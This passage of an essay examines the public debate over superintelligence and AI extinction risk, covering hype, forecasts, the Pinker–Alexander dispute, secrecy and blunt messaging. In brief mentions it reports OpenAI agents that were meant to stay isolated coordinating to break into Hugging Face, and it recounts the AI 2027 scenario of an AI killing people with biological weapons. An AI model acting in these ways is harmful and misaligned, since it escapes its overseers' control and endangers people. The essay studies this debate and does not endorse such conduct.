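Nordmann's targets included Bostrom, who had written that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well prove false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof, much as creationists do when they demand absolute proof of evolution. The comparison seems unfair, because Bostrom, in the passage Nordmann quoted, asked people only to consider a possibility. That possibility has also become harder to dismiss. In October 2026, an essayist in Prospect who thought AGI scientifically meaningless still acknowledged that the AI industry often presents it as its "holy grail". This doesn't prove Bostrom right about 2050, but it shows that a thought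 experiment can become a business plan within twenty years, and Nordmann's advice doesn't help us guess which ones will.

Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, repeated the warning for nanotechnology, while agreeing that its ethics mattered. But if ethicists waited until a technology was likely, scientists would get no advice when they could most easily change course. A remote danger may also deserve more attention than a likely nuisance if it would be bad enough. A later paper, *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

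Even so, people who write about AI risk can make the mistake Nordmann described. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI with his criticism in mind. They found that almost none discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that any such AI would depend on, and that some treated machine consciousness as merely a matter of time. An engineer or economist who noticed these gaps would have good reason to trust the papers less. This harm to credibility comes from weak arguments, and better arguments could repair it. The review left out books, blogs and commentaries, where much of the debate takes place.

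### Wrong ideas about the AI we have

Talk of superintelligence may also mislead people about the systems they already use. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars in computing, literature, education and other fields. The scholars thought popular stories presented AI as either a miracle cure or a catastrophe. Almost all said superintelligence was better suited to fiction than to reality. They feared that the public associated AI with the Terminator and so overlooked how it was being used in advertising or policing.

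Several also noticed that films about rebellious machines pit humans against the machine and hardly show the designers and operators responsible for it. Someone who has learned to think of AI this way may not ask which company deployed a faulty system or who approved it.

Chubb and colleagues say they studied scholars' beliefs about these stories, not the stories themselves. They did not test whether hearing about superintelligence leads people to overrate chatbots. The scholars mostly blamed film-makers, the media and technology companies, and said much less about people who work on AI risk. But one scholar mentioned the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, and added that the risks that are easiest to talk about may not be the greatest.

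Some of the scholars' own statements have dated badly. One scientist said that no AI system could do anything like what most humans can, because such systems were inflexible and good only at narrow tasks. Three years later Richards and colleagues, who wanted less talk of superintelligence, wrote that AI had already surpassed people at many tasks and arguably had some understanding of the world. Understating AI's abilities can distort expectations as much as overstating them, since anyone who believed the scientist would have been poorly prepared for ChatGPT.

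In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Grba (2025) makes a broader accusation of hype. He argues that terms such as AGI and superintelligence are vague enough to support almost any claim, and that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began. In these stories, he writes, we can usually replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. This is a useful test, and some of Kurzweil's promises may fail it. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion may be wrong, but it passes the test because it depends on machines being things that people design, which would make no sense if the machine were a deity.

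Grba is one of the few critics to discuss credibility directly. He reports that other scholars have criticised a lack of "intellectual rigor and moral credibility" in the study of existential risk. Part of his evidence is that most researchers in the field are white men from wealthy countries, and that Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, received a 25-year prison sentence in 2024 for fraud and related crimes. These facts would have hurt the field's reputation even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence in public. The complaint about vague terms is more relevant, because a scientist who asks what superintelligence would consist of and gets no clear answer has a reason to stop listening.

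### Fear as advertising

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at more than 10%. The technology critic Paris Marx responded in Zeteo that this was what some people in the industry "want us to believe", and advised readers not to assume that the industry is the most trustworthy guide to where its technology is heading.

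A company that says its product might end civilisation also implies that the product could do almost anything else, which may interest investors and customers. The warning also makes the company look responsible. Grba adds that leading AI companies often argue that only firms with strong internal controls should have a licence to build AGI, a rule that would protect them from smaller competitors. The Prospect essayist finds "boosters" and "doomers" more alike than one might expect, because both proclaim the technology's "awesome power". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some people such forecasts "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part". Sincere warnings can have this effect too, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that doomers ended up helping the AI laboratories.

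But some facts fit this explanation poorly. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and frightened voters are likely to demand more regulation. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions, even though Meta would also have benefited if fear were good advertising. Coxon gave his warning as he resigned, when he no longer had an employer's product to sell.

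Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, answer the charge in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that an executive's motives have no bearing on how a smarter-than-human machine would behave. They add that they and others were warning about superintelligence years before today's AI companies existed, and that they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. They also accuse executives of playing down the danger when it suits them. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in 2023 he listed concerns to Congress including privacy, disinformation and economic impacts without mentioning that threat.

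They are right that motives can't settle whether the danger is real. But Marx was asking whom to trust, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that motives are slight evidence about that. A warning is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you start with a 10% estimate that the danger is real. An executive who profits from alarm has a 90% chance of warning you if it is real and an 80% chance if it isn't. His warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%. An academic with nothing to gain has a 50% chance of warning you if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Her warning should raise your estimate from the same 10% to about 36%.

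Fear is good for business, so an executive's warning about AI is very weak evidence of danger. But the warning does not make the danger less likely, and people who conclude from the business motive that the danger is imaginary have gone too far.

This criticism bears most directly on credibility. If audiences can't tell academics from executives, they may discount both. Academics can try to prevent this by keeping their distance from AI companies, though few people in the field are wholly independent. Yudkowsky and Soares say they had no corporate incentives when they began to warn of the risk, but Grba notes that technology entrepreneurs have given existential risk research ample funding.

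### Percentages and the people who give them

Hubinger's figure shows how easily a percentage can mislead. Prospect reported it as a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. The Irish Times reported that an Anthropic researcher had given the same odds by the next football World Cup, in 2030. This shortens the period by more than half, but the percentage looks equally exact in both reports.

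Véliz distrusts such figures even when journalists copy them correctly. "Predictions are all over the place because we are clueless," she argues, comparing two forecasts. In 2023 a group of nine expert forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Another study, which drew on 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%.

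Part of the gap arises because the questions differ. Killing most people is not the same as extinction, and 2200 is a century later than 2100. But one figure is about eighty times the other, which suggests real disagreement too. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which she could hardly judge if we were completely clueless. Wide disagreement doesn't make a danger small, and a government that hears estimates from below 1% to about 30% has no good reason simply to choose the lowest.

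According to Bareis and colleagues, numbers are persuasive because they carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" and make the people who give them look like experts on the future. Someone who describes what might happen and admits how uncertain it is sounds less authoritative, even if she knows just as much.

The Prospect essayist thinks journalists make this worse by assuming that the people who build AI must know best. When Hinton told the television programme Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." The essayist quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how "expertise is being constructed" in such coverage and wants to hear from many other kinds of expert. She has a point, because building chatbots teaches an engineer something about how the next one may behave, but the chance of extinction also depends on what governments,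 armies and rival companies do. Coxon, who had worked at two leading companies, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His account is good evidence of what his colleagues believe, but not necessarily that they are right.

Véliz also fears that frightened people will hand power to those who promise safety but do not deserve the power. This harm would occur because people believed the warnings, so it is not evidence that the warnings lose credibility.

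Precise figures probably make a speaker more credible at first, but she may lose that credibility if people later discover how little supports them. None of these critics shows that this has happened. A careful speaker can say how she reached her figure, exactly what event and date it refers to, and how much others disagree. Avoiding numbers is not obviously more honest. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" without giving a figure, which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Those odds would justify very different amounts of effort.

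## The case that sound reasoning needs open debate

Supporters of restraint and critics of hype both consider how talk of superintelligence affects its audience. Defenders of open debate also consider how silence affects the people who stay silent. Those people need someone to find their mistake if they are wrong about the danger, and they need to know how many of their colleagues agree if they are right. A researcher can expect to lose some standing by speaking and still think it worthwhile, because the field would reason worse in private.

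### Mistakes that insiders miss

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and sceptic about AI doom, thought the AI risk field had already cut itself off from outside knowledge. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called its discussions "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and even real AI. He said people in the field started with a couple of assumptions and then added one dubious step after another.

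Overrating even two steps of a long argument can make its conclusion seem much more likely than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that an argument has seven steps and its supporters think each one is 90% likely if the earlier ones hold. The conclusion is then about 48% likely. If an outsider shows that two of the steps are only 50% likely, the conclusion's probability falls to about 15%. People who already accept the conclusion have little reason to look for those two steps, and they may all lack the training to notice them.

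In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Riley Harris summarised for the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher David Thorstad found a weak step in the argument for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom had claimed that a roughly constant amount of design effort doubled the capacity of computers every eighteen months. If so, a machine that added to that effort would make the next doubling come sooner. But economists found that the industry kept up this pace only by putting far more money and labour into research. By one leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

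Thorstad also objected that one component that is hard to speed up can hold back all the rest, and that physical and financial limits get tighter as chips get denser. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold in fifty years, he added, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet he designed the computer. Thorstad replied that this shows, at most, that a small gain in ability sometimes brings a large gain in what someone can design, while an intelligence explosion needs that to happen at every stage.

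The disagreement depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than further improvements get harder to find. Suppose that each time an AI system doubles its ability, it also does research twice as fast. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, and the first takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third just under seven. On paper, the number of doublings within four years is then unlimited. If every doubling instead takes three times as much work, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns alone can't rule out an intelligence explosion.

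One reader of Harris's summary made much the same point, citing economic models in which growth accelerates despite strong diminishing returns. The person who replied conceded that strong enough assumptions about growth would produce this result, and asked for evidence that they were true. Readers also found that they meant different things by "singularity". One meant an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, which could happen while people stayed firmly in control. Another wanted to know whether machines could overpower everyone. Thorstad's objections may succeed against one of these claims and fail against the other, and readers might never have noticed this if they had all used the word the same way.

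The discussion then turned from growth to credentials. One participant advised a critic's institute to hire people with economics doctorates and publish in leading journals, or else defer to the existing literature. Another had argued against spending time on economists at all, suspecting that their real objection was "this is crazy, so I reject the premise" and that winning them over would do little for the field's influence. This participant still thought talking to economists would be a better start than writing a paper for them. Those suspicions are poor reasons to avoid economists. If specialists in growth find a theory of explosive growth crazy, its supporters need to find out why, whether or not the specialists have influence.

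### Pinker and Alexander

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. On 20 September 2026 he challenged Pinker on social media to a public debate. The exchange turned to motives before it reached any arguments, with Alexander accusing Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male and that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, denied ever criticising Alexander personally, and asked him to distinguish attacks on ideas from attacks on people.

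Pinker thought that people who predict doom imagine intelligence as a single quantity, which rises from animals through dull and clever humans to a machine that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that he needed nothing more philosophical. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also recalled a spoof paper that claimed to prove machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. A snake may be longer than a person but thinner, yet people readily agree that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

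This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments. A machine that reasons a thousand times faster than a chemist may still have to wait for a reaction to finish, and such delays matter a great deal in estimating how quickly a superintelligence could become dangerous.

Earlier arguments about language models let readers compare the forecasts with what happened. Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. One critic had found that such models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get this right, and GPT-4 did. Alexander says Pinker had guessed otherwise.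 Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家*.

The correction was partial, since Pinker still thought talk of doom was exaggerated and unhelpful. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wanted independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wanted better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. They agreed more about what to do than their tone suggested, and it took a public exchange to show this.

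The debate also returned to motives. Alexander told Pinker that after dealing with the arguments he would "move on to directly impugning your honor". On 15 October Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered people who suspected AI companies of issuing warnings to raise their share prices or get rid of competitors. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, had already argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks on people who warned about AI, though he conceded that well-funded groups were also spreading the warnings. By then each side was investigating the other's funding, but being right about that would not have shown that either side was right about AI.

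### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Researchers may hide what they believe because everyone around them seems to disagree. In an invented example, 60 of a laboratory's 100 researchers privately think that AI could cause human extinction. Five of the 60 would say so in public if one colleague already had, and another 54 would if at least ten had. The last one would go first, but only if something provoked her. Until then nobody speaks, and a visitor concludes that the laboratory isn't worried.

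Then she resigns in protest and explains why. The five join her, but no one else does, because the other 54 are still waiting for ten people to speak first. The visitor sees six eccentrics in a laboratory of 100. But suppose four of the 54 had been slightly braver and had needed only six colleagues to go before them. They would have spoken next, making ten, and the remaining 50 would have followed. The total would have been 60 instead of six, even though all 100 people held the same opinions about AI in both cases.

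So the number of people who speak can be a very poor guide to the number who are worried. The example also shows a gap in Hurford's advice to spend "weirdness points" carefully. He treated the reputational penalty for an odd opinion as something a speaker has to accept, but the penalty falls as more people express the opinion. A researcher who stays silent to protect the field's credibility helps keep the penalty high for her colleagues.

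The same thing can happen to doubters. An employee of an institute founded to prevent extinction may think the danger is exaggerated but wait for someone else to say so first. Open debate would help her too, and it might make the institute less confident.

The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave the wider problem a name. They used "discourse impairment" for situations in which people and institutions fail to assess and deal with existential risks from AI because they have trouble communicating about them. They classed it as a hazardous social condition, which makes the catastrophes themselves more likely, and suggested four ways it could come about:

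- Alarmism, if people raise too many fears that turn out to be unreasonable and the whole subject comes to seem inflammatory.
- Politicisation, if opinions about the risk line up with political parties, as opinions about climate change have.
- Worries about secrecy, if researchers come to think that sharing what they know would spread dangerous information.
- Science fiction, if planning for safety reminds people of exciting stories and they take it less seriously than they should.

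Two of these, alarmism and science fiction, are reasons for restraint, so the authors weren't simply arguing for saying more. They wanted someone to check whether AI researchers feel comfortable telling each other and the public what they honestly think, and whether public opinion matches expert opinion. They cited an argument that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers do the same, then even though nobody has lied to them, politicians who follow the published estimates will prepare for too small a risk.

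Critch and Krueger also avoided basing their case on superintelligence. They argued that AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence, and coined the term "prepotence" for the property that worried them. This let them discuss extinction openly and at length without first persuading anyone that superintelligence was possible.

Events in autumn 2026 look like the invented laboratory. The essayist in Prospect found it odd that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher at Anthropic, had caused such a stir, since Bostrom and others had been saying similar things for years. It is less odd if many people were waiting for others to speak up. The following month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a continuing "preference cascade" in *AI #189*, pointing to another resignation and a day of testimony in New York City. He thought opponents were trying to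 halt it with personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety. Such attacks could work without changing anyone's opinion, by making the next person less willing to speak. Employment can also make people less willing to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers of AI.

But Mowshowitz is firmly on the side of the people speaking out, and they may have either found their courage or changed their minds. They had reason to change their minds. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal recounts that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Confidential surveys taken before and after could help distinguish the two explanations. Alexander cites one from 2024 in which over half of 1,580 AI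 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, so concern was widespread well before Coxon resigned.

### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. The cold had caused O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, to fail. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned his managers of a catastrophe. On the day before the launch he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. One NASA official asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the company's managers overruled their engineers.

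*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) used this case to argue again for the principle Price had earlier called "High stakes/low bar". NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who contributed to the official inquiry, found that the engineers he asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. Over 25 launches, the managers' figure implies about a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a shuttle, and the engineers' figure implies more than one in five.

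Price argues that people should set the burden of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. If AI could kill eight billion people, anyone who wants to set the concern aside needs a far stronger case than someone who only wants others to look into it. He suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk: the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million.

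One objection Price considers is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI catastrophe of the kind engineers might have for a rocket failure. He answers that the difference is one of degree. He argues that NASA had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks usually have to work with rough and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

The other objection is Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill a billion people. You don't believe him, but if tiny probabilities of enormous harm always justify action, he can outweigh your doubts by threatening to kill a trillion. If "big bang, low bar" had no limit, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop anything. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people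 raising the alarm. He also thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. Even the low estimate of 0.38% that Véliz cited is about 1 in 260.

This answers the mugger, but it makes the principle depend on knowing who the experts are. Price thinks people often attack the messenger because they have an interest in the outcome or dislike the message. He wants decision-makers to ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. That is sensible, but each side in the quarrels of 2026 believed its own attacks did bear on credibility.

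His principle is also a better argument for investigating a danger than for publicising it. Boisjoly needed to convince a manager with the power to stop the launch, not the public, and a closed committee could have stopped it if it had listened. Price wanted a wider discussion because AI had no institutions with the authority to assess such warnings. Until it did, the responsibility fell on scientific academies, on journals such as *Nature*, whose dismissive editorial had prompted his article, and on anyone else who could influence the debate.

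Price's argument works best if false alarms do little harm, as when a doctor keeps a healthy patient in hospital overnight. But Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about crying wolf, because a public warning that seems to have been wrong may make people ignore the next one. If so, a false alarm also raises the chance of missing the real danger later. This narrows the gap between the harm from false alarms and the harm from missed dangers.

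### Strategy behind closed doors

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, complained in 2019 about conversations she had had on AI risk. People told her that someone else, perhaps DeepMind or China, would soon develop AGI and wouldn't make it safe, so their own side had to develop it first. They also said they had to discuss strategy in private to avoid giving others the wrong ideas. Taylor thought these claims generally had little evidence behind them and rested on scary stories, with no record of similar threats having come true.

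If she was right, secrecy kept critics from testing the argument for secrecy. The claims that a race was under way and that discussing it would make it worse came up only among people who already believed them. The reasoning is also flattering to whoever uses it. Several laboratories could each decide in private that they alone would be careful, and speed up in response to one another.

The best reply is that some information is dangerous to share, which researchers call an information hazard. Physicists who thought in 1940 that an atomic bomb was feasible had good reason not to explain why in a journal. Suppose an AI researcher expects AGI within five years because she has noticed that two existing techniques would work well together. If she publishes her reasons, another laboratory may combine the techniques sooner, but if she publishes only the date, people have to take her word for it.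 And if explaining her secrecy would also give the idea away, she can't answer the suspicion that she has no argument.

Discussing only the strategy and leaving out the technique may still be hazardous, since a plan can reveal what its makers know. The general idea of superintelligence may also be hazardous if it inspires people to build it. Pinker noted the irony that many of the people driving the race to release AI products come from the community that had warned about the risks.

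None of this justifies keeping everything private. The researcher could publish her forecast and say how much of it rests on reasons she is withholding. She could show those reasons to an outsider she and her critics both trust. She should also consider that she may be wrong, since most technical forecasts are. The more likely she is to be wrong, the less harm publication will do and the more she needs someone to check her work. Taylor's complaint is strongest against people who take none of these steps.

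### Vivid stories and borrowed opinions

Critics have to hear an argument before they can correct it, but that doesn't require a formal debate in front of an audience. Pinker turned down Alexander's invitation because he considers formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". They reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward clever put-downs, and let whoever chooses the audience affect the vote. Pinker had taken part in only one, where the writer Malcolm Gladwell began by calling his hair effeminate. Alexander agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth, though he had proposed one.

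Written argument has a similar weakness. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. If there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, a 10% chance that it would use biological weapons to do so and a 10% chance that it would trigger them with a spray, the chance of that ending is 0.2%. A reader who remembers the spray may think *AI 2027* claimed far more than it did, and a critic can make the whole argument look silly by quoting the story. Pinker (2026) opened his long November rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, with that passage.

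Few people will have read the whole exchange. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) has Rand award Pinker the win by two and a half points to one. Rand also thinks the public saw "a frightened man and a calm man" and had little idea what they were arguing about. If so, the debate may have taught its audience more about the two men's temperaments than about AI.

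People who can't judge the arguments might do better to ask what the experts think. Pinker is a psychologist and Alexander a psychiatrist, so a reader who followed both closely would still not have heard from a working AI researcher. Price's first rule for unfamiliar risks is to listen to experts, as far as you can identify them. The participant who told Thorstad's critics to defer to the economic literature gave the same advice, but about different experts. Economists know about growth, engineers know about AI systems, and neither group has special knowledge of what governments would do in a crisis.

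Deferring to experts also depends on open debate among them. A layperson who follows the majority of experts gains something only if those experts formed their opinions partly by examining the evidence and said what they thought. If 95 out of 100 researchers have adopted the opinion of the other five, the layperson is relying on five people without knowing it. And if most of the researchers are keeping their real views to themselves until a colleague speaks first, she is deferring to an opinion they don't hold.

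## Whether to warn bluntly or to speak of familiar harms

A researcher addressing the public may think that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but know that her listeners worry more about their jobs and their children. She can tell them what she fears most, or she can talk about harms they already recognise and hope this leads to laws that also reduce the larger danger. Campaigners who share her fear disagree about which approach works better.

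### The argument for courage

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urged people to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He wrote the essay a few months before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that listeners are more likely to treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as a serious problem that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have also warned about.

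Soares described a dinner in late 2024 where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence was a much bigger worry, because it could wipe out humanity and the process might start within three years.

He also thought that milder messages look evasive. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares writes that people argue badly for things they consider secondary. Their reasoning sounds slightly off, and listeners conclude that they are either confused or hiding something. On this view, restraint harms a speaker's credibility instead of protecting it. The page gives three more reasons to be direct: frank talk about superintelligence gets a better reception, solutions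 to deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop companies from building superintelligence, and there may not be time to lead people up to the subject over many years.

Soares used "courage" to mean naming the problem you actually care about, which you can do politely. You can tell a senator that he needn't agree, offer to explain your reasons, and meanwhile work with him on whatever you both want.

### The seven endorsements

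Soares's main evidence was the response to advance copies of the book. He thought he and Yudkowsky had asked only seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and the seventh said they were too busy, which Soares admitted might have been a polite way of saying they weren't interested.

Soares acknowledged that his evidence was filtered in several ways. Few of the celebrities the authors emailed without an introduction had replied. Most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book in private. Nearly everyone the authors could reach through a slight connection, such as Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, responded well. Soares was also relying partly on memory, because the table in which they tried to record their attempts had "devolved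 into chaos".

Other selection effects could matter more. He did not explain how he and Yudkowsky picked the seven, and authors tend to approach people they expect to be sympathetic. Someone who dislikes a book will usually decline to endorse it without saying why. Seven is also a very small sample. Even if the seven had been chosen at random from national security professionals, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

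The book's website prints statements from six people with national security careers. All six had left government, so they could praise an alarming book without having to defend it to voters or a superior. Serving politicians had more to lose, and Soares acknowledged that none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. What he reports may therefore be better evidence of what people in Washington think than of what they can safely say there.

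Endorsing the book also doesn't mean accepting its conclusion. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but added that this might be a failure of his own imagination, and he thought the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration. This may be the best evidence in the set that bluntness need not damage credibility, because Shanahan respected the authors without agreeing with them.

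But nobody sent the same seven people a milder book, which they might have liked just as much or more. They also had a whole book of argument, whereas most of the public will hear only a sentence or two. In reply to a similar worry, Soares said that the endorsements would have been surprising even if he had picked only the best, since "you usually just can't find cherries like those". That is a fair answer to anyone who thought no serious person would endorse such a book, but it doesn't show that blunt warnings work better than mild ones.

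### The bill that both sides claimed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters, some of whom were his friends, to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. They wrote a more modest bill, and the legislature weakened it further. By Soares's account, the final version more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports.

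One of the drafters took the veto as proof that Soares's advice had been wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if they had watered it down a little more. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz complained about regulations that would put America behind China, and that J. D. Vance said they would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Neither seemed to be thinking about extinction. Soares thought the bill's modesty was partly to blame, since people who really believed that everyone was going to die would ask for more than an annual report.

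Both theories predict that a moderate bill would fail, so its failure isn't evidence for one over the other. Someone would have had to send Newsom a weaker bill to test the drafter's theory, or a bolder one to test Soares's. The outcome also depended on one man, and a different governor might have signed the same bill. Each side could then have found a way to explain that too.

The two friends may not have disagreed about the bill's chances. In the comments, Soares recalled saying at the time that a bolder bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he warned that hindsight might have distorted his memory. If that was his view, the defeat of a bolder bill would not have proved him wrong. One commenter asked which opponent he thought a stronger bill would have won over, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would have liked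 it even less. In reply, Soares mostly described the harm he thought the mild bill had done by implying that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously, and that annual reports might be enough to deal with the problem.

Soares interpreted other ambiguous signs just as hopefully. In January 2025 Cruz asked Elon Musk, somewhat dismissively, about "killer robots annihilating humanity". Later that year Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, said he did not know whether the United States could pause AI development, because China might continue. Some of Soares's friends found both remarks discouraging, but he was encouraged that the two men were at least discussing the real danger. If ignoring extinction shows that mild messages fail, and scoffing at it shows that blunt messages are getting through, it is hard to see what a politician could say that would count against bluntness. Soares admitted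 that such evidence was hard to interpret.

The endorsements affected the drafter more than the argument about the bill did. They were "slightly breaking" the drafter's sense of the Overton window, the range of views that people can state in public without losing standing. But the drafter noted that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. One commenter thought the window had moved almost entirely because AI systems had become more capable. Soares agreed that this was part of the reason, but said congressional staff had been receiving him well since the summer of 2023.

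### Calling it obvious, and calling it unlikely

Soares recommended treating the danger as an obvious threat. One commenter agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to act as though a claim is obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid or is an ideologue, and they lose an easy opening to disagree and ask for reasons. The commenter preferred to tell people which claims are easier to accept, for example that it is easier to believe AI will be enormously important than that it might want to take our possessions.

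Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend. He complained that people in his community argue so much about whether the chance of extinction is 25% or 90% that they sound unsure of everything when an official asks about it. He wanted them to start with a point most of them accept, that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. This makes his advice easier to defend but less distinctive, since his critic would presumably not object to a speaker beginning with her strongest point.

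Another commenter worried about speakers who say that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. Most people often hear such arguments, for example from insurance salesmen, and have learned to ignore them. The commenter had noticed that many critics of effective altruism think it relies on this argument, which they regard as a trick. As with Price and Pascal's mugging, the problem disappears if the probability isn't small, and Soares said that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks it is. He attributed the tiny-probability argument to a lack of courage, saying that people who believe the danger is substantial use it to sound moderate.

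Others replied that they knew of informed sceptics who put the risk at about 1% or lower. Soares's rule is awkward for such people. A researcher who thinks the risk is 1% and wants the government to act on it has to say so to be honest, but she will then sound as if she is making the very argument that puts people off.

A speaker can also be frank about the danger without knowing what to demand. One participant, answering from the 25% point of view, could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying how, since some ways of stopping might make things much worse. The participant compared such a demand to that of Iranian leftists who had confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime.

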